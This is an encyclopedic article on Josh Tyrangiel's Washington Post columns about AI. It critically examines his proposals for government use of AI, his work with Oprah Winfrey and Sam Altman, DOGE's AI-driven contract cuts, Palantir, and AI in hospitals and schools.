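# Josh Tyrangiel's Washington Post columns on AI's social and political effects

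## Who is Josh Tyrangiel, and what kind of column did he write?

Josh Tyrangiel (born 1972) is an American journalist, magazine editor and television producer who in 2023 became The Washington Post's first columnist on artificial intelligence. He wrote in the paper's opinion section about how AI might affect government, education, medicine and the news business. In his best-known column, published in March 2024, he urged the US government to rebuild its services around AI. He is now a staff writer at The Atlantic, and his book *AI for Good*, which grew out of the column, came out in May 2026.

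Tyrangiel is a generalist who had spent more than two decades running newsrooms and making television before he began writing about AI. He approached the technology as an editor would, by looking for people who were using it and asking them how it went.

### Career

Tyrangiel grew up in Baltimore, studied English and American history at the University of Pennsylvania and earned a master's in American Studies at Yale. He first worked at the music magazines Vibe and Rolling Stone and in MTV's newsroom. TIME hired him in 1999 as a staff writer and music critic. He was later its London correspondent and national editor, took over its website in 2006, and rose to deputy managing editor.

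In November 2009 Bloomberg L.P., the financial information company, made him editor of BusinessWeek, a struggling weekly it had just acquired. He relaunched it as Bloomberg Businessweek in 2010. Two years later it won the National Magazine Award for general excellence, and the trade paper Advertising Age named him Editor of the Year. Bloomberg then expanded his job to include television and, from 2014, everything its media arm published. He left in October 2015.

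He next worked at Vice Media. According to Bloomberg CityLab's *Josh Tyrangiel*, a biography from his time at the Post, he was executive vice president of news there and created Vice News Tonight, a news programme that began on HBO in October 2016. HBO cancelled it in 2019, and he left Vice that summer. He has since produced documentaries, some through his own company, Backstory Partners. He also has a newsletter, *Human, In the Loop*. Its title plays on "human in the loop", an engineers' term for a system in which AI informs or alerts a person, who makes the decision.

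### The Post column

Tyrangiel's column began in 2023 and had presumably ended by the time he joined The Atlantic in 2025, though neither date is exact. According to *AI For Good* (2026), News Items' notes to a podcast interview with him, David Shipley hired Tyrangiel to cover AI shortly after taking charge of the Post's opinion pages. Shipley was already running and expanding the section in January 2023, when he took on seven new writers at once (Ahmed, 2023, *WaPo Opinion adds seven contributors*). In the spring of 2024, the podcast host Pablo Torre introduced an episode with Tyrangiel by writing that he had got the job "last year".

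Torre also mentions that the beat took him from the Department of Defense to sports. His speakers' agency, in Lyceum Agency's *Josh Tyrangiel*, picks out five columns:

- "Let AI Remake the Whole U.S. Government (and Save the Country)", March 2024. He proposed running whole agencies on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme of 2020 and 2021 to develop, make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. He laid out the case himself in a television interview that month, PBS's *Josh Tyrangiel* (2024). Some of the column's wording also survives in a hostile write-up, The National Pulse's *WaPo*, including his complaint about the Biden administration that "the vision remains so small compared with the possibilities".
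- "A Mothra vs. Godzilla Battle Looms Over AI", on or shortly before 6 February 2024. The battle was The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Best of AI's *Is AI a wolf?* (2024), a summary of a Post newsletter of that date, has him giving the AI side the edge.
- "College Students Are Dropping Out in Droves. Two Sisters, and AI, Might Fix That". As the title indicates, it was about two sisters' attempt to use AI to keep students enrolled.
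- "A New AI Predicts When We Die. It Says More About How We Live". This concerned life2vec, a model that, as Scientific American describes it, treats human lives like language and estimates whether a person will die within a certain period.
- "Someday Soon, We'll Miss AI's Hallucinations". Here he took up the best-known defect of chatbots and, to go by the title, found something in it to like.

The agency lists the last three columns by title only. The other two are dated within about five weeks of each other in early 2024, when ChatGPT was a little over a year old and most newspaper opinion readers were still learning what it was.

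### The technology he was writing about

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces language by predicting what comes next. Its basic training rewards it for continuing text the way people would have written it. This makes its answers fluent and usually true, since much of what people write is true. But LLMs also "sometimes just make things up," as the programmer Willison writes on his blog, because a model that hasn't reliably learned a fact can still produce a plausible sentence about it. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

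Structured data is information held in fixed fields and codes, such as tax rules or benefit records. A person's date of birth is in one field and their monthly benefit in another, so an ordinary computer program can fetch either directly.

Tyrangiel used this contrast when he explained AI to Walter Isaacson, the biographer who interviewed him for PBS. He said that AI "is math" and that it had terrible public relations because the companies selling it had never explained the basics. He conceded that some models would hallucinate, but said an LLM was "perfect" for turning structured information, such as that at the Internal Revenue Service or in the food benefit programme SNAP, into conversation.

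That is half right. A system that looks up the rule or record first and then has the model put it into plain words will make far fewer errors than a model answering from memory. But the model can still misread the question, apply the wrong rule or garble a correct figure. Structured data gives you something to check the answer against, though somebody still has to build the check.

### How he builds a column

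Tyrangiel told the programme Seattle's Morning News in 2026 that he "kept running into this very basic question" of what AI is good for, according to the television station KIRO 7. He had found the stock answers, such as that it would cure cancer, unsatisfying. To get a better one, he looked for somebody who had already used AI on a practical problem, got that person to explain the job in detail, and then asked what would happen if a whole institution worked that way.

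The government column is the fullest example of his method. According to News Items, which reprints the publisher's account of the book, his interest in AI began with a late-night YouTube video of Gustave Perna, the retired four-star general who had organised the distribution of Covid vaccines. In the version Tyrangiel gave on PBS, Perna arrives in Washington with three colonels, no plan and no money. He has to keep track of drug makers, truckers, state agencies and health providers, and even whether the country is producing enough plastic for vaccine vials. Software that brings all this information together solves his problem. Tyrangiel then generalises from this one case, asking, "what if you could operation Warp Speed entire government functions?"

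To explain why the government hadn't already done this, Tyrangiel went to people who had tried to change it. One was Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. Two months before the column appeared, she had advised a Senate committee on using AI in public services, in testimony published as *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (Pahlka, 2024). Tyrangiel credits her with teaching him how procurement rules drive both good software and good staff out of government. Another was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who called government "the perfect enemy of software". Where Tyrangiel had no source of his own, he relied on other people's reporting, such as the investigative newsroom ProPublica's work on inspector general reports about veterans' hospitals. On jobs, he reported what economists told him and said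 plainly that nobody knew the answer.

This approach has clear advantages. Perna knew things about vaccine logistics that appear in no technical paper on AI, and a reader who would give up on a paragraph about data integration will follow a story about a general who is short of plastic. The approach also kept Tyrangiel away from executives with a product to sell and people predicting the end of the world, the two kinds of source who dominated coverage at the time. Torre invited him on for that reason.

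Tyrangiel's sources are often judging their own work. On PBS he called Perna's appointment "the entire reason" that vaccines could reach all fifty states at the same time, and said that the answer to the general's problem turned out to be AI-driven software. This account reflects the general's view of the programme. A virologist, a factory manager or a state health officer would have put other causes first, and a sceptical reader would want to know how much credit the software deserves before applying the lesson to the tax service. Schmidt made his career in software, so it is not surprising that he blames the customer. Pahlka is a more useful source because she had worked inside the institution she was criticising.

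The circle was also rather small. Isaacson mentioned on air that he had sat with Schmidt on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. He mostly supported the argument with his questions, though he did press on whether regulation would make the United States lose its lead. And a writer who looks for people who made AI work will meet fewer people who tried it and gave up. In *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, Paul Barrett (2026) called the book "vigorously reported" and "glass-half-full" in the same sentence.

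### Oprah Winfrey and Sam Altman

Two projects outside the Post put him much closer to the industry. The first was *AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special*, an hour-long prime-time program that Tyrangiel executive-produced and ABC scheduled for 12 September 2024. ABC's *Good Morning America* described the special's purpose as "demystifying the technology" and listed its guests as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee, and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI.

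Critics complained about Oprah's AI television special before anyone had seen it. Gruber (2024), on the blog Daring Fireball, passed on a report by Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica that critics questioned the guest list and the framing. Slashdot's *Oprah's Upcoming AI Television Special Sparks Outrage Among Tech Critics* reproduces a passage in which one of them called the programme an "extended sales pitch for the generative AI industry".

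The fullest attack came from the technologist and blogger Anil Dash. In *How Oprah will screw up the AI story*, Dash (2024) predicted that the programme would present AI as a handful of recent commercial products, mostly ones in which Altman and Gates had a financial stake. He expected it to leave out organised labour, the use of people's data without their consent, and the military use of AI to choose targets, and to discuss danger only as the loss of creative jobs or as far-off scenarios. He wrote that the result would be a commercial for AI vendors. Dash said he had not seen any of the programme before writing. He criticised Winfrey and did not mention Tyrangiel.

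The broadcast was less cheerful than that. Laughing Place, an entertainment site, described two interviewees who were truly frightened of what unregulated AI might do, and a closing conversation with the novelist Marilynne Robinson about her hopes and fears. Gallaga's *Oprah Meets AI* records Winfrey's last words as "the stakes for all of us could not be higher", which is not how a commercial would normally end. But Dash's better point still holds. People who fear that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful agree with the people selling it about how powerful it is, and pairing the two leaves out critics of how the companies get their data or treat their workers.

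Global Village Space's *Oprah Winfrey Explores AI, Skepticism, and Potential in Special Interview* raised a weaker objection. It faulted Altman for telling viewers that AI learns the concepts in its training data, on the grounds that AI only predicts likely words. But a system trained to predict words may well have to learn concepts to do it.

Four months later, Tyrangiel told Bloomberg Businessweek (2025) that the special was aimed at ordinary viewers with "almost no idea of what artificial intelligence is". He wasn't addressing the critics, though this is the nearest thing to a reply from him. It is a fair reason for keeping the special elementary, but it doesn't explain the choice of guests.

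Tyrangiel was talking to his old magazine because he had just interviewed Altman for the cover of its February 2025 issue. By his account, Altman's side approached him two years after the launch of ChatGPT and a year after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then taken him back. Altman's staff said Altman wanted to set the record straight. Tyrangiel spent two consecutive days with him in San Francisco and was most surprised by how willing Altman was to discuss the firing, and how angry he still was.

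The interview produced some useful news. Keegan's *Altman* (2025) highlights Altman's admission that he released ChatGPT against his own team's advice. Altman also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking) would arrive during Donald Trump's term, and conceded that he had changed what he meant by the term AGI. Other exchanges were gentler. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Tyrangiel observes that OpenAI had managed to "corner the market" on top researchers, often with less money than its rivals, and asks what the pitch was. Altman answers that it was simply to come and build AGI, an idea so heretical at the time that only the really talented signed up. This is a good story, but it flatters OpenAI, and Tyrangiel's question had already accepted that the company attracted the best researchers.

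Tyrangiel knew that Altman tailored what he said to his audience. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that before the Winfrey special, Altman had asked who the audience was and had then delivered something "perfect for that kind of viewer". For Bloomberg's readers, Altman changed his subjects and his level of detail. Tyrangiel said he was very impressed and compared Altman to Steve Jobs. One could also conclude, less admiringly, that if a chief executive asks for the interview himself and fits his account to each audience, readers need more from the interviewer than a faithful transcript.

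Lyceum Agency says that Tyrangiel also advises companies, nonprofits and government agencies on "narrative strategy", which it describes as helping leaders turn complex ideas into stories that influence public understanding. The agency doesn't name clients or give dates, so it is unclear whether any of them were in the AI business or whether the work overlapped with his years at the Post. Its statement is not evidence that the work shaped his columns.

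## Why did he want the US government to adopt AI on a large scale?

Tyrangiel thought Americans were defending a government that worked badly, and that they had seen a better one for a few months in the pandemic. His March 2024 column starts with Operation Warp Speed, in which software combined thousands of data sources so that General Perna could see what existed and where it was. Many agencies similarly have records scattered across old systems, so Tyrangiel concluded that the government should run whole agencies the same way it ran the operation.

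He wanted AI in many parts of government. The quotations and summary in The National Pulse cover the tax service, public health surveillance, traffic management and disaster preparedness. They also include an admiring description of how software from Palantir, a US company, helps Ukraine's army. Palantir's software joins an organisation's scattered data and shows it on dashboards. His whole argument depends on what the software did in the vaccine case.

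### What the Warp Speed software did

Palantir built the platform, which officials called Tiberius after Captain Kirk's middle name. *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery* (Simunaci, 2020) gave the official account when the first doses went out. Tiberius took in census figures, data from the government's vaccine tracking system and data from commercial logistics companies. It tracked the vaccine and the kits of needles and syringes from factory to clinic.

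Each week federal staff used the platform to divide the available doses among 64 states, territories and large cities, in proportion to the number of adults in each. If 5 million doses were available and a state had 3% of the country's adults, it got 150,000. State officials then used the platform to choose which hospitals and doctors' offices would receive the doses, and distributors shipped them there. The platform could also show where priority groups, such as nursing home residents, lived by zip code.

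Palantir's software may have used machine learning somewhere, perhaps in forecasting, but the step that decided how many vaccine doses each state got was basic arithmetic. Deacon Maddox, Warp Speed's chief of plans, told Air Force Medicine that the allocation algorithm was simple: the team put in estimates of production, adjusted for risk, and divided by population. A February 2021 New York Times report, reprinted in San Jose Inside as *Where do coronavirus vaccine doses go and who gets them*, also calls the formula simple, though some health officials complained that it was a black box to them. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, says in its review of Tyrangiel's book that some of the people who ran the effort deny AI played a role.

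So when Tyrangiel said on PBS that the answer to Perna's problem was "A.I.-driven software", he was using the term very loosely. His publisher went further, claiming in the book's description in News Items that the end of the pandemic depended on AI's ability to handle logistical data, which is hard to take seriously. Warp Speed does support the more modest claim that officials make better decisions when somebody has cleaned and joined their data, and plenty of agencies could use that help.

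Operation Warp Speed is much weaker evidence for large language models, which the public had barely heard of in 2020. When Isaacson pointed out in the interview that generative AI had arrived since Warp Speed, Tyrangiel described something different, a "communications layer" that would answer citizens' questions at any hour and in any language. He was making two proposals, one for tidier data inside government and one for a chatbot for the public, and the vaccine programme tested only the first.

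It was also an unusually favourable test, because Warp Speed had emergency powers, billions of dollars and an effective vaccine. By Simunaci's account, no personal or health information entered Tiberius, whereas nearly every service Tyrangiel wanted to rebuild would need such information.

### Taxes, food benefits and veterans

Taxes were his easiest case because the rules and the figures on a return are both structured data. He promised viewers that within three years, anyone using a big tax service would have their taxes "done by A.I." He reasoned that if everyone was going to file with AI anyway, the government might as well provide one central system and spare people the cost of a private one.

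The prediction was already true in a weak sense when he made it, because TurboTax and H&R Block had both added AI assistants for that filing season. About a week before the interview, Geoffrey Fowler, the Post's technology columnist, had tried them and found that both gave wrong or useless answers to a large share of his questions. They did poorly at a task Tyrangiel called "perfect" for a language model, although models have improved enormously since. For the prediction to be true in a stronger sense, a model would have to work out the return itself instead of helping people through conventional tax software. There is no good evidence that the big services had gone that far by late 2026, and his three-year deadline is March 2027.

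The government started a central tax filing service in 2024 without a chatbot. Washington Monthly (2026) reports that the service, a free tool from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) called Direct File, won high marks from government auditors and was popular with taxpayers. The Trump administration later dropped it.

Tyrangiel said that 44% of human decisions on eligibility for SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, were wrong, so some people went hungry and others got benefits they didn't deserve. He argued that AI could surely improve on that by organising the information for the people making the decisions.

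The number almost certainly comes from the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP and publishes two error rates. The payment error rate measures how much money states overpay or underpay, and it was a little under 12% in 2023. The case and procedural error rate runs as high as 44%. It covers only cases in which a state refused, suspended or ended benefits, and it counts a late decision or a defective notice as an error even if the household was ineligible. So it is wrong to say that officials misjudge eligibility 44% of the time.

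Oddly, the correct reading helps part of his case. Software could plausibly fix missed deadlines and confusing letters without anyone having to trust it to decide who gets food aid. But the states already use software to process claims and generate many of those letters, so "human-driven" doesn't quite describe the errors either.

Tyrangiel's most ambitious example was veterans' care. He wanted each veteran to have a "god view" of their own care, with their records in one place, and someone at the Department of Veterans Affairs to see the same view. Staff could then notice that a patient had severe post-traumatic stress and check how often anyone had been in touch. An automated system would ask veterans how they were feeling and immediately pass them to a person if it detected distress. He said explicitly that the system would not be the counsellor. He proposed starting with this one use,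 learning from it, and setting a national goal of halving veteran suicides in a year.

His figure of 18 suicides a day is sound. The VA's annual report on suicide prevention counted 6,392 veteran suicides in 2021, or 17.5 a day. But that total covers all veterans, and roughly six in ten of those who died had not used VA health care in that year or the year before. If the new system had prevented every suicide among the VA's recent patients, the total would have fallen by about 40%. To meet the goal of halving it, the VA would also have had to reach veterans it wasn't treating, and a better view of patient records wouldn't have helped it find them.

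Tyrangiel defended the goal by saying that the country had made and distributed vaccines in six months. But distribution was a bottleneck for vaccines because the vaccines worked, and there is no equally reliable remedy for suicide waiting to be distributed. Automated check-ins might still save lives. The VA was already using a statistical model, REACH VET, to identify high-risk patients for clinicians to contact, and a sensible version of his plan would have tested whether the check-ins improved on that before anyone promised a number.

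### Why the government buys software badly

Tyrangiel's explanation for the lack of progress is the best part of his argument, and he owed much of it to Jennifer Pahlka. Software companies never treat a product as finished, because they keep changing it as they see how people use it. A civil servant has to ask for money to buy a definite thing, and will have trouble getting approval for something that "will never be done". Purchasing rules also accumulate, because removing old ones is dull work that wins nobody credit.

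Congress then holds officials responsible for following those rules. Officials who follow them get bad software, while those who take a risk may have to explain it at a hearing. Either way, talented people leave, which makes the next purchase worse.

This is persuasive, but it is also a problem for his own proposal. AI is software, and an agency that can't buy an ordinary database sensibly will not find it easier to buy a language model, which changes every few months and is harder to test. Tyrangiel's answer was that politicians would have to accept some risk, and that a big enough goal might get them to. Pahlka, by contrast, had told the Senate that January that good results would not depend mainly on "how much or how little we constrain AI's use". In her view, an agency needs capable people before the technology does it much good.

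He thought neither party wanted large-scale adoption. Democrats disliked it because it might mean fewer federal jobs. Many Republicans, he said, were invested in proving government illegitimate, so they didn't want to make it work better. His description of the Republicans looks prescient after 2025, but he didn't foresee that an administration could be keen on AI and hostile to the agencies using it.

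### The objections

The National Pulse, a right-wing site, considered the proposal sinister. It described the Ukrainian example as a way "to kill people more efficiently" and warned that AI drones in US military simulations had turned on their operators. That story is unreliable because the Air Force colonel who told it in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment and no such simulation had taken place. But the site also quoted Tyrangiel's weakest sentence on risk. He had asked whether the risk of AI was worse than 18 veterans killing themselves each day, and answered, "I don't think so." Adopting AI would not stop all of these suicides, so he should have compared the deaths it would prevent with any harm it might add, but he had no estimate of either.

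Other critics worried about the people who rely on public services. De Liban and Marwick (2024), in *AI Can't Solve Government Waste*, warned in the month after Trump's election that AI in these services might hurt vulnerable Americans. De Liban had seen this happen as a legal aid lawyer in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut the hours of home care that the state gave disabled people. That system was far cruder than a modern language model. But the people it hurt couldn't find out why they had lost care or whom to argue with, and a more capable model doesn't automatically solve that problem.

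Some of the most practical objections came from Danny Werfel, whom Tyrangiel admired. Tyrangiel visited him a week before the 2024 election, when Werfel was commissioner of the IRS, and described the visit in a May 2026 Atlantic article that Writing Partners reposted. Werfel began with the obstacles. The law reserves some functions for government employees. The IRS can't force everyone to use a chatbot, because it has to serve people who file on paper as well as those with smartphones. Many AI products don't meet its privacy and security requirements. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Werfel also knew of a 2023 study which found that biased algorithms had led the IRS to audit Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

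Werfel then listed what the agency was doing with AI anyway, and very little of it resembled what the 2024 column described. Taxpayers who called still talked to a person. Kaschit Pandya, the chief technology officer, had used AI to reorganise thousands of pages of dense manuals so that staff on the phone could find answers quickly. Other tools routed calls and helped staff spot complicated tax evasion.

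The agency was also using language models to replace its old code. Its master file of individual taxpayers ran on about 2 million lines of code in languages that few living engineers know. In 2014, the IRS began replacing it by pairing old programmers with new ones, who wrote modern versions of the code as the old programmers explained it. By November 2024, the job was 90% done. For the equally large file on businesses, Pandya planned to have AI extract the logic of the old code and give developers a draft to build on. According to Tyrangiel, AI was doing in days what had taken months on the earlier project.

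The IRS example is better evidence for AI in government than Warp Speed is, because it involves the technology Tyrangiel was recommending and an agency with no emergency powers. It also points to a slower approach than the moonshot he had wanted in 2024. Werfel told him that the IRS moves in "five-degree turns", and by 2026 Tyrangiel was praising people who fixed manuals. Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that nobody at the IRS was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency, and that the IRS had no process for making sure those investments served its overall goals.

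### What DOGE did with AI

In January 2025 the new Trump administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk. DOGE superficially resembled Tyrangiel's call for outside technologists, with backing from the top, to remake agencies quickly.

Within weeks, *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, by security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025), cited a Washington Post report that Musk's group was running sensitive government data through AI programs to look for spending to cut. Lawfare summarised further reports that DOGE staff were using AI to monitor communications, had downloaded material to unauthorised servers, and were trying to consolidate data from different agencies. In June, the research institute Data & Society (2025) was particularly concerned about health data being combined with IRS records,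 because privacy laws govern health information.

Tyrangiel's idea came closest to being tested at the VA, the agency he most wanted to fix. Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur who wanted to improve government, joined DOGE and wrote a program that used AI to choose VA contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the program gave the model only the opening part of each contract, and that the model sometimes made up a contract's value. Lavingia said he had expected people who understood the VA's services to check the results. According to emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE's AI Cut Support for Veterans Care*, that apparently didn't happen, and the VA lost some critical contracts. DOGE fired Lavingia after 55 days.

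In March 2025 the IRS said it had paused its modernisation programmes. Werfel had resigned on Inauguration Day, four acting commissioners followed in three months, and thousands of staff took buyouts. Werfel told Washington Monthly that progress "not only stopped, but it reversed". Ethics Unwrapped quotes Tyrangiel's book, which calls most of the people DOGE sent there "dilettantes or vandals" and the exercise "performance art disguised as policy". KFF Health News' *She Co-Founded the Office That Became DOGE. Now, She Sees 'Irresponsible Transformation.'* reports milder criticism from Pahlka, who called DOGE's approach "very indiscriminate" and worried that it would harm people who depend on benefits.

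This mostly counts against a different proposal from Tyrangiel's. He wanted AI to help officials give people better service, with a person making the decisions. DOGE wanted cuts, and at the VA the expert check on the model's output apparently never took place. Schneier and Sanders make the same distinction in *AI in Government*, on Schneier on Security. They think another administration could have used these tools to translate government services for people who don't speak English, help immigration judges with routine work, or do a first review of the documents in Social Security disability claims. Some 30,000 people a year die waiting for a decision on those claims.

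But Tyrangiel still deserves some criticism. In the column, he asked for speed, joined-up data and a greater tolerance for risk, and DOGE had all of these. It lacked good intentions, and he had described no mechanism to protect the public in that case. He has since added the condition himself, saying on PBS in May 2026 that however good the technology, it works only for people who "want to have a government", and that otherwise AI can be as destructive as it is productive. He is right, and this is quite a concession, because elections change who runs the government, and a database that one administration builds to help veterans will pass to the next.

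He has also become firmer about keeping people in charge. In 2024, Isaacson asked him whether the public would accept a machine deciding on their benefits. Tyrangiel said "they will for sure" and thought it was a couple of years away, though he had said earlier in the conversation that he wasn't proposing to let AI decide. By June 2026, he was telling an audience that AI must add to human judgement and that people must be able to oversee its output, according to Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways From "AI for Good"* (2026).

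Federal agencies, meanwhile, have adopted AI on a large scale without adopting his plan. In April 2025 the White House budget office told every agency to adopt AI faster. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites the government's inventory, which listed 3,611 uses of AI as of 13 April 2026. Of these, 1,818 were in operation or on trial. Agencies put 445 in the "high-impact" category, which is for systems whose output can affect a person's legal rights or access to important services, and the VA reported nearly half of those (215). The inventory counts a small transcription tool and a system for screening benefit claims as one use each, and the totals don't show whether services improved.

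### Palantir

Tyrangiel's interest in government use of AI came more directly from Palantir than his fondness for General Perna suggests. Max Chafkin (2026), who reviewed the book for The New York Times and has written a biography of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, points out that the video behind Tyrangiel's "AI awakening" came from a Palantir conference. So the example that started his interest was a customer's testimonial at a vendor's event. It may be accurate, but a reporter would normally want to confirm it with another source.

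On PBS in 2026 he defended the company by calling its work "almost comically dull". He repeated its chief architect's description of the staff as plumbers, who straighten out data pipelines, clean the data and display it on clear dashboards. He attributed hostility to the company to personalities and mystique, citing Thiel's support for Trump, the company's quarrels with the military establishment and its name, taken from *The Lord of the Rings*.

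Isaacson, who comes from New Orleans, replied that Palantir had used facial recognition from cameras all over that city to follow people. He seems to have confused two programmes. Palantir analysed data for the New Orleans police from 2012 to 2018, in an arrangement that few people in the city knew about, while the live facial recognition came later and used a private non-profit's cameras. Tyrangiel didn't dispute the example. He said people naturally reject such systems if nobody includes them in the process or tells them how they might benefit, and then talked about the need for trust.

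That answer addresses public relations, but Isaacson's example was about power, and for that the connections between databases are the important part. A street-corner camera, a licence record and a tax file reveal little separately. Palantir sells the service of joining them, which lets someone search them all together and follow a person around.

The current example is immigration. According to The Nation (2026), Palantir has an open-ended contract worth $1 billion with the Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses its software. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says the product requires its users to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Software can limit who sees a record and log who looked at it, but the agency that buys the software usually decides who has access, so the protection depends on the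 agency. Barrett, who liked the book and once worked for Tyrangiel, thought he made a mistake in dismissing the argument over Palantir as "kind of trivial".

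## What did he say AI would do for patients, students and workers?

Outside government, Tyrangiel most liked systems that warn people of a possible problem. The software flags a student who may be about to drop out, or a patient who may have a dangerous infection, and a person decides what to do. These warnings are useful only if they are right often enough and somebody can act on them, and his examples vary a lot in both respects.

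### College dropouts and life2vec

The two sisters in his column about college dropouts are almost certainly Carolina and Claudia Recchi, who founded the New York company EdSights. They grew up in Rome and struggled as first-generation students at American colleges. They cited the finding that only 56% of students who started college in 2012 graduated within six years (reported in Shrivastava, 2019, *Why are college students dropping out*).

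Colleges usually look for struggling students by watching attendance and grades. According to Glover (2020), in *EdSights Launches Chatbot to Improve Student Retention*, the Recchis thought this missed what was going on with students. Their chatbot texts students to ask how they are doing, and machine learning identifies those likely to leave so that staff can contact them. This is sensible because a student who has run out of money may have good grades until the week she leaves.

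Fixing the dropout problem, as the column's headline suggested chatbots might, is harder. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University in 2016, a chatbot that texted admitted students about deadlines and paperwork raised the share who enrolled by about three percentage points. That is a good return on a cheap tool, but forgotten paperwork is an easy problem to fix. If a student tells a chatbot that they can't pay the rent, the college still has to find the money to help.

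Another column was about life2vec, a model from Denmark, where the state keeps unusually complete records on its residents. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, treated each event in the records, such as a diagnosis or a new job, like a word, and a person's sequence of events like a document. The model learned patterns in data on 6 million Danes. The researchers then used it to predict outcomes including personality and time of death, according to the Technical University of Denmark's announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023).

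The model became famous for its predictions about death. Sumability's *New AI Model Predicts Life Events by Analyzing Human Experiences*, a summary of the research, reports that it was just over 78% accurate in predicting whether a person would die within four years. Press accounts at the time said that half of the people in the test group had died, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

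Death is much rarer among the general public. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 middle-aged people will die in the next four years, and that the model correctly classifies 78% of them and 78% of the survivors. It will flag about 16 of the 20 who die, but also about 216 of the 980 who live, so only about 7% of the people it flags will die.

Sune Lehmann, who led the research, told Communications of the ACM that he chose death to get people's attention, and might have picked income if he had known how far the story would spread. He spent his winter holiday correcting misconceptions, including a newspaper's claim of "eerily exact accuracy".

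The title of Tyrangiel's column overstates what the model does by claiming that it predicts "when we die", since it was tested only on whether someone would die within four years. The title also claims that the model reveals more about how we live, which is close to Lehmann's own view. He said in DTU's announcement that the exciting part was "not so much the prediction itself" as the aspects of the data that made it possible. This is a good reason for social scientists to be interested in life2vec, but it is less obvious how a doctor would use it, because knowing that a patient has a high risk of dying within four years doesn't provide a treatment.

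### The sepsis alarm

Tyrangiel's main medical example in *AI for Good* is sepsis, the body's out-of-control reaction to an infection. It suits a warning system because it can kill quickly and treatment works best early, when the symptoms look like a cold or dehydration. According to Vital City, he followed people using AI for the book at the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system based in Ohio, and at places as different as the IRS and an Indiana school district.

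Tyrangiel said on PBS in May 2026 that the clinic's software monitors every patient who comes in, sorts the risk of sepsis into three levels and beeps. "That's all it does," he said, and the doctors then take over. He said the clinic cut sepsis deaths by 41% in a year of using the software, or about a thousand lives saved "in part" by AI and doctors working together.

The clinic had also trained its staff to look out for sepsis, and Barrett reports that its leaders don't give AI all the credit. Clinicians may have been more alert just because they knew the software was monitoring their work. Barrett gives a different period for what is presumably the same result, a fall of 40% from 2021 to 2024. The software also raised too many false alarms, which took up nurses' and doctors' time, and according to Ethics Unwrapped it hadn't reached its target of 90% accuracy when the book came out.

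Measuring from 2021 could also have exaggerated the software's effect, because Covid was still filling American hospitals that year and deaths would probably have fallen anyway. And a hospital that gets better at spotting sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no more patients survive. A before-and-after figure can't separate these effects from the software's, so the clinic would have to compare similar wards with and without the alarm over the same months.

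A 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues, which looked at a similar alarm at five other hospitals, suggests a smaller but still impressive effect. Patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours were about 19% less likely to die in hospital than those whose doctors didn't. The study wasn't a randomised trial either, and doctors may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to help. The Cleveland software probably saved some of Tyrangiel's thousand, but nobody can say how many.

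He told the Aspen Economic Strategy Group that clinicians learned most from the alarm when they could compare its diagnosis with their own knowledge of sepsis. This is plausible, and it means a hospital with fewer experienced staff might get less out of the same software.

The clinic was trying AI on several other problems. Administrators used Palantir software to see which patients were about to leave and which beds would be free. Tyrangiel said this had cut emergency room waits by 90 minutes. Doctors used AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write the notes. Tyrangiel told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, that scribes save younger doctors an hour or two a day, but older doctors don't want to change how they work by describing the whole examination aloud.

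The most futuristic project was a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient's heart that doctors could run tests on instead of the patient. Two doctors had been working towards this for about seven years. Ethics Unwrapped reports that very few doctors at the clinic were using its AI approach to heart scans when the book came out.

### Khanmigo in the classroom

In Tyrangiel's reporting, the AI tutor Khanmigo did more for teachers than for pupils. Khan Academy, the non-profit that Sal Khan built around free video lessons, developed it with OpenAI, which had approached Khan before releasing ChatGPT. The developers had to teach the model not to give answers away. They also had to correct made-up facts and mistakes in elementary mathematics, and according to Barrett, their corrections kept producing new errors. Language models have since become so good at school mathematics that such mistakes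 are now a much smaller problem.

Getting pupils to use Khanmigo was harder. Barrett reports that 53 school districts with 65,000 students tried it. A superintendent in Indiana told Tyrangiel that many of her students "don't know how to ask questions", and a student in Newark said Khanmigo was nothing like having an actual teacher. Khan told Tyrangiel that the self-motivated children were "getting it", while some of the others were only fishing for answers.

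In June 2026, when North Carolina was considering spending $10 million on Khanmigo, Khan said it had been "a non-event" for a lot of students, according to Ethics Unwrapped. He later complained about how people had taken his comments. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan wrote that he wasn't lowering expectations or walking away from the work. But his hopes have shrunk. The McGraw Prize quotes him calling AI "part of the solution" and saying the biggest lever is investment in "the human systems".

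EdSights partly avoids this problem because its chatbot starts the conversation. Khanmigo mostly responds to questions, and the pupils who most need a tutor are often the least likely to ask them.

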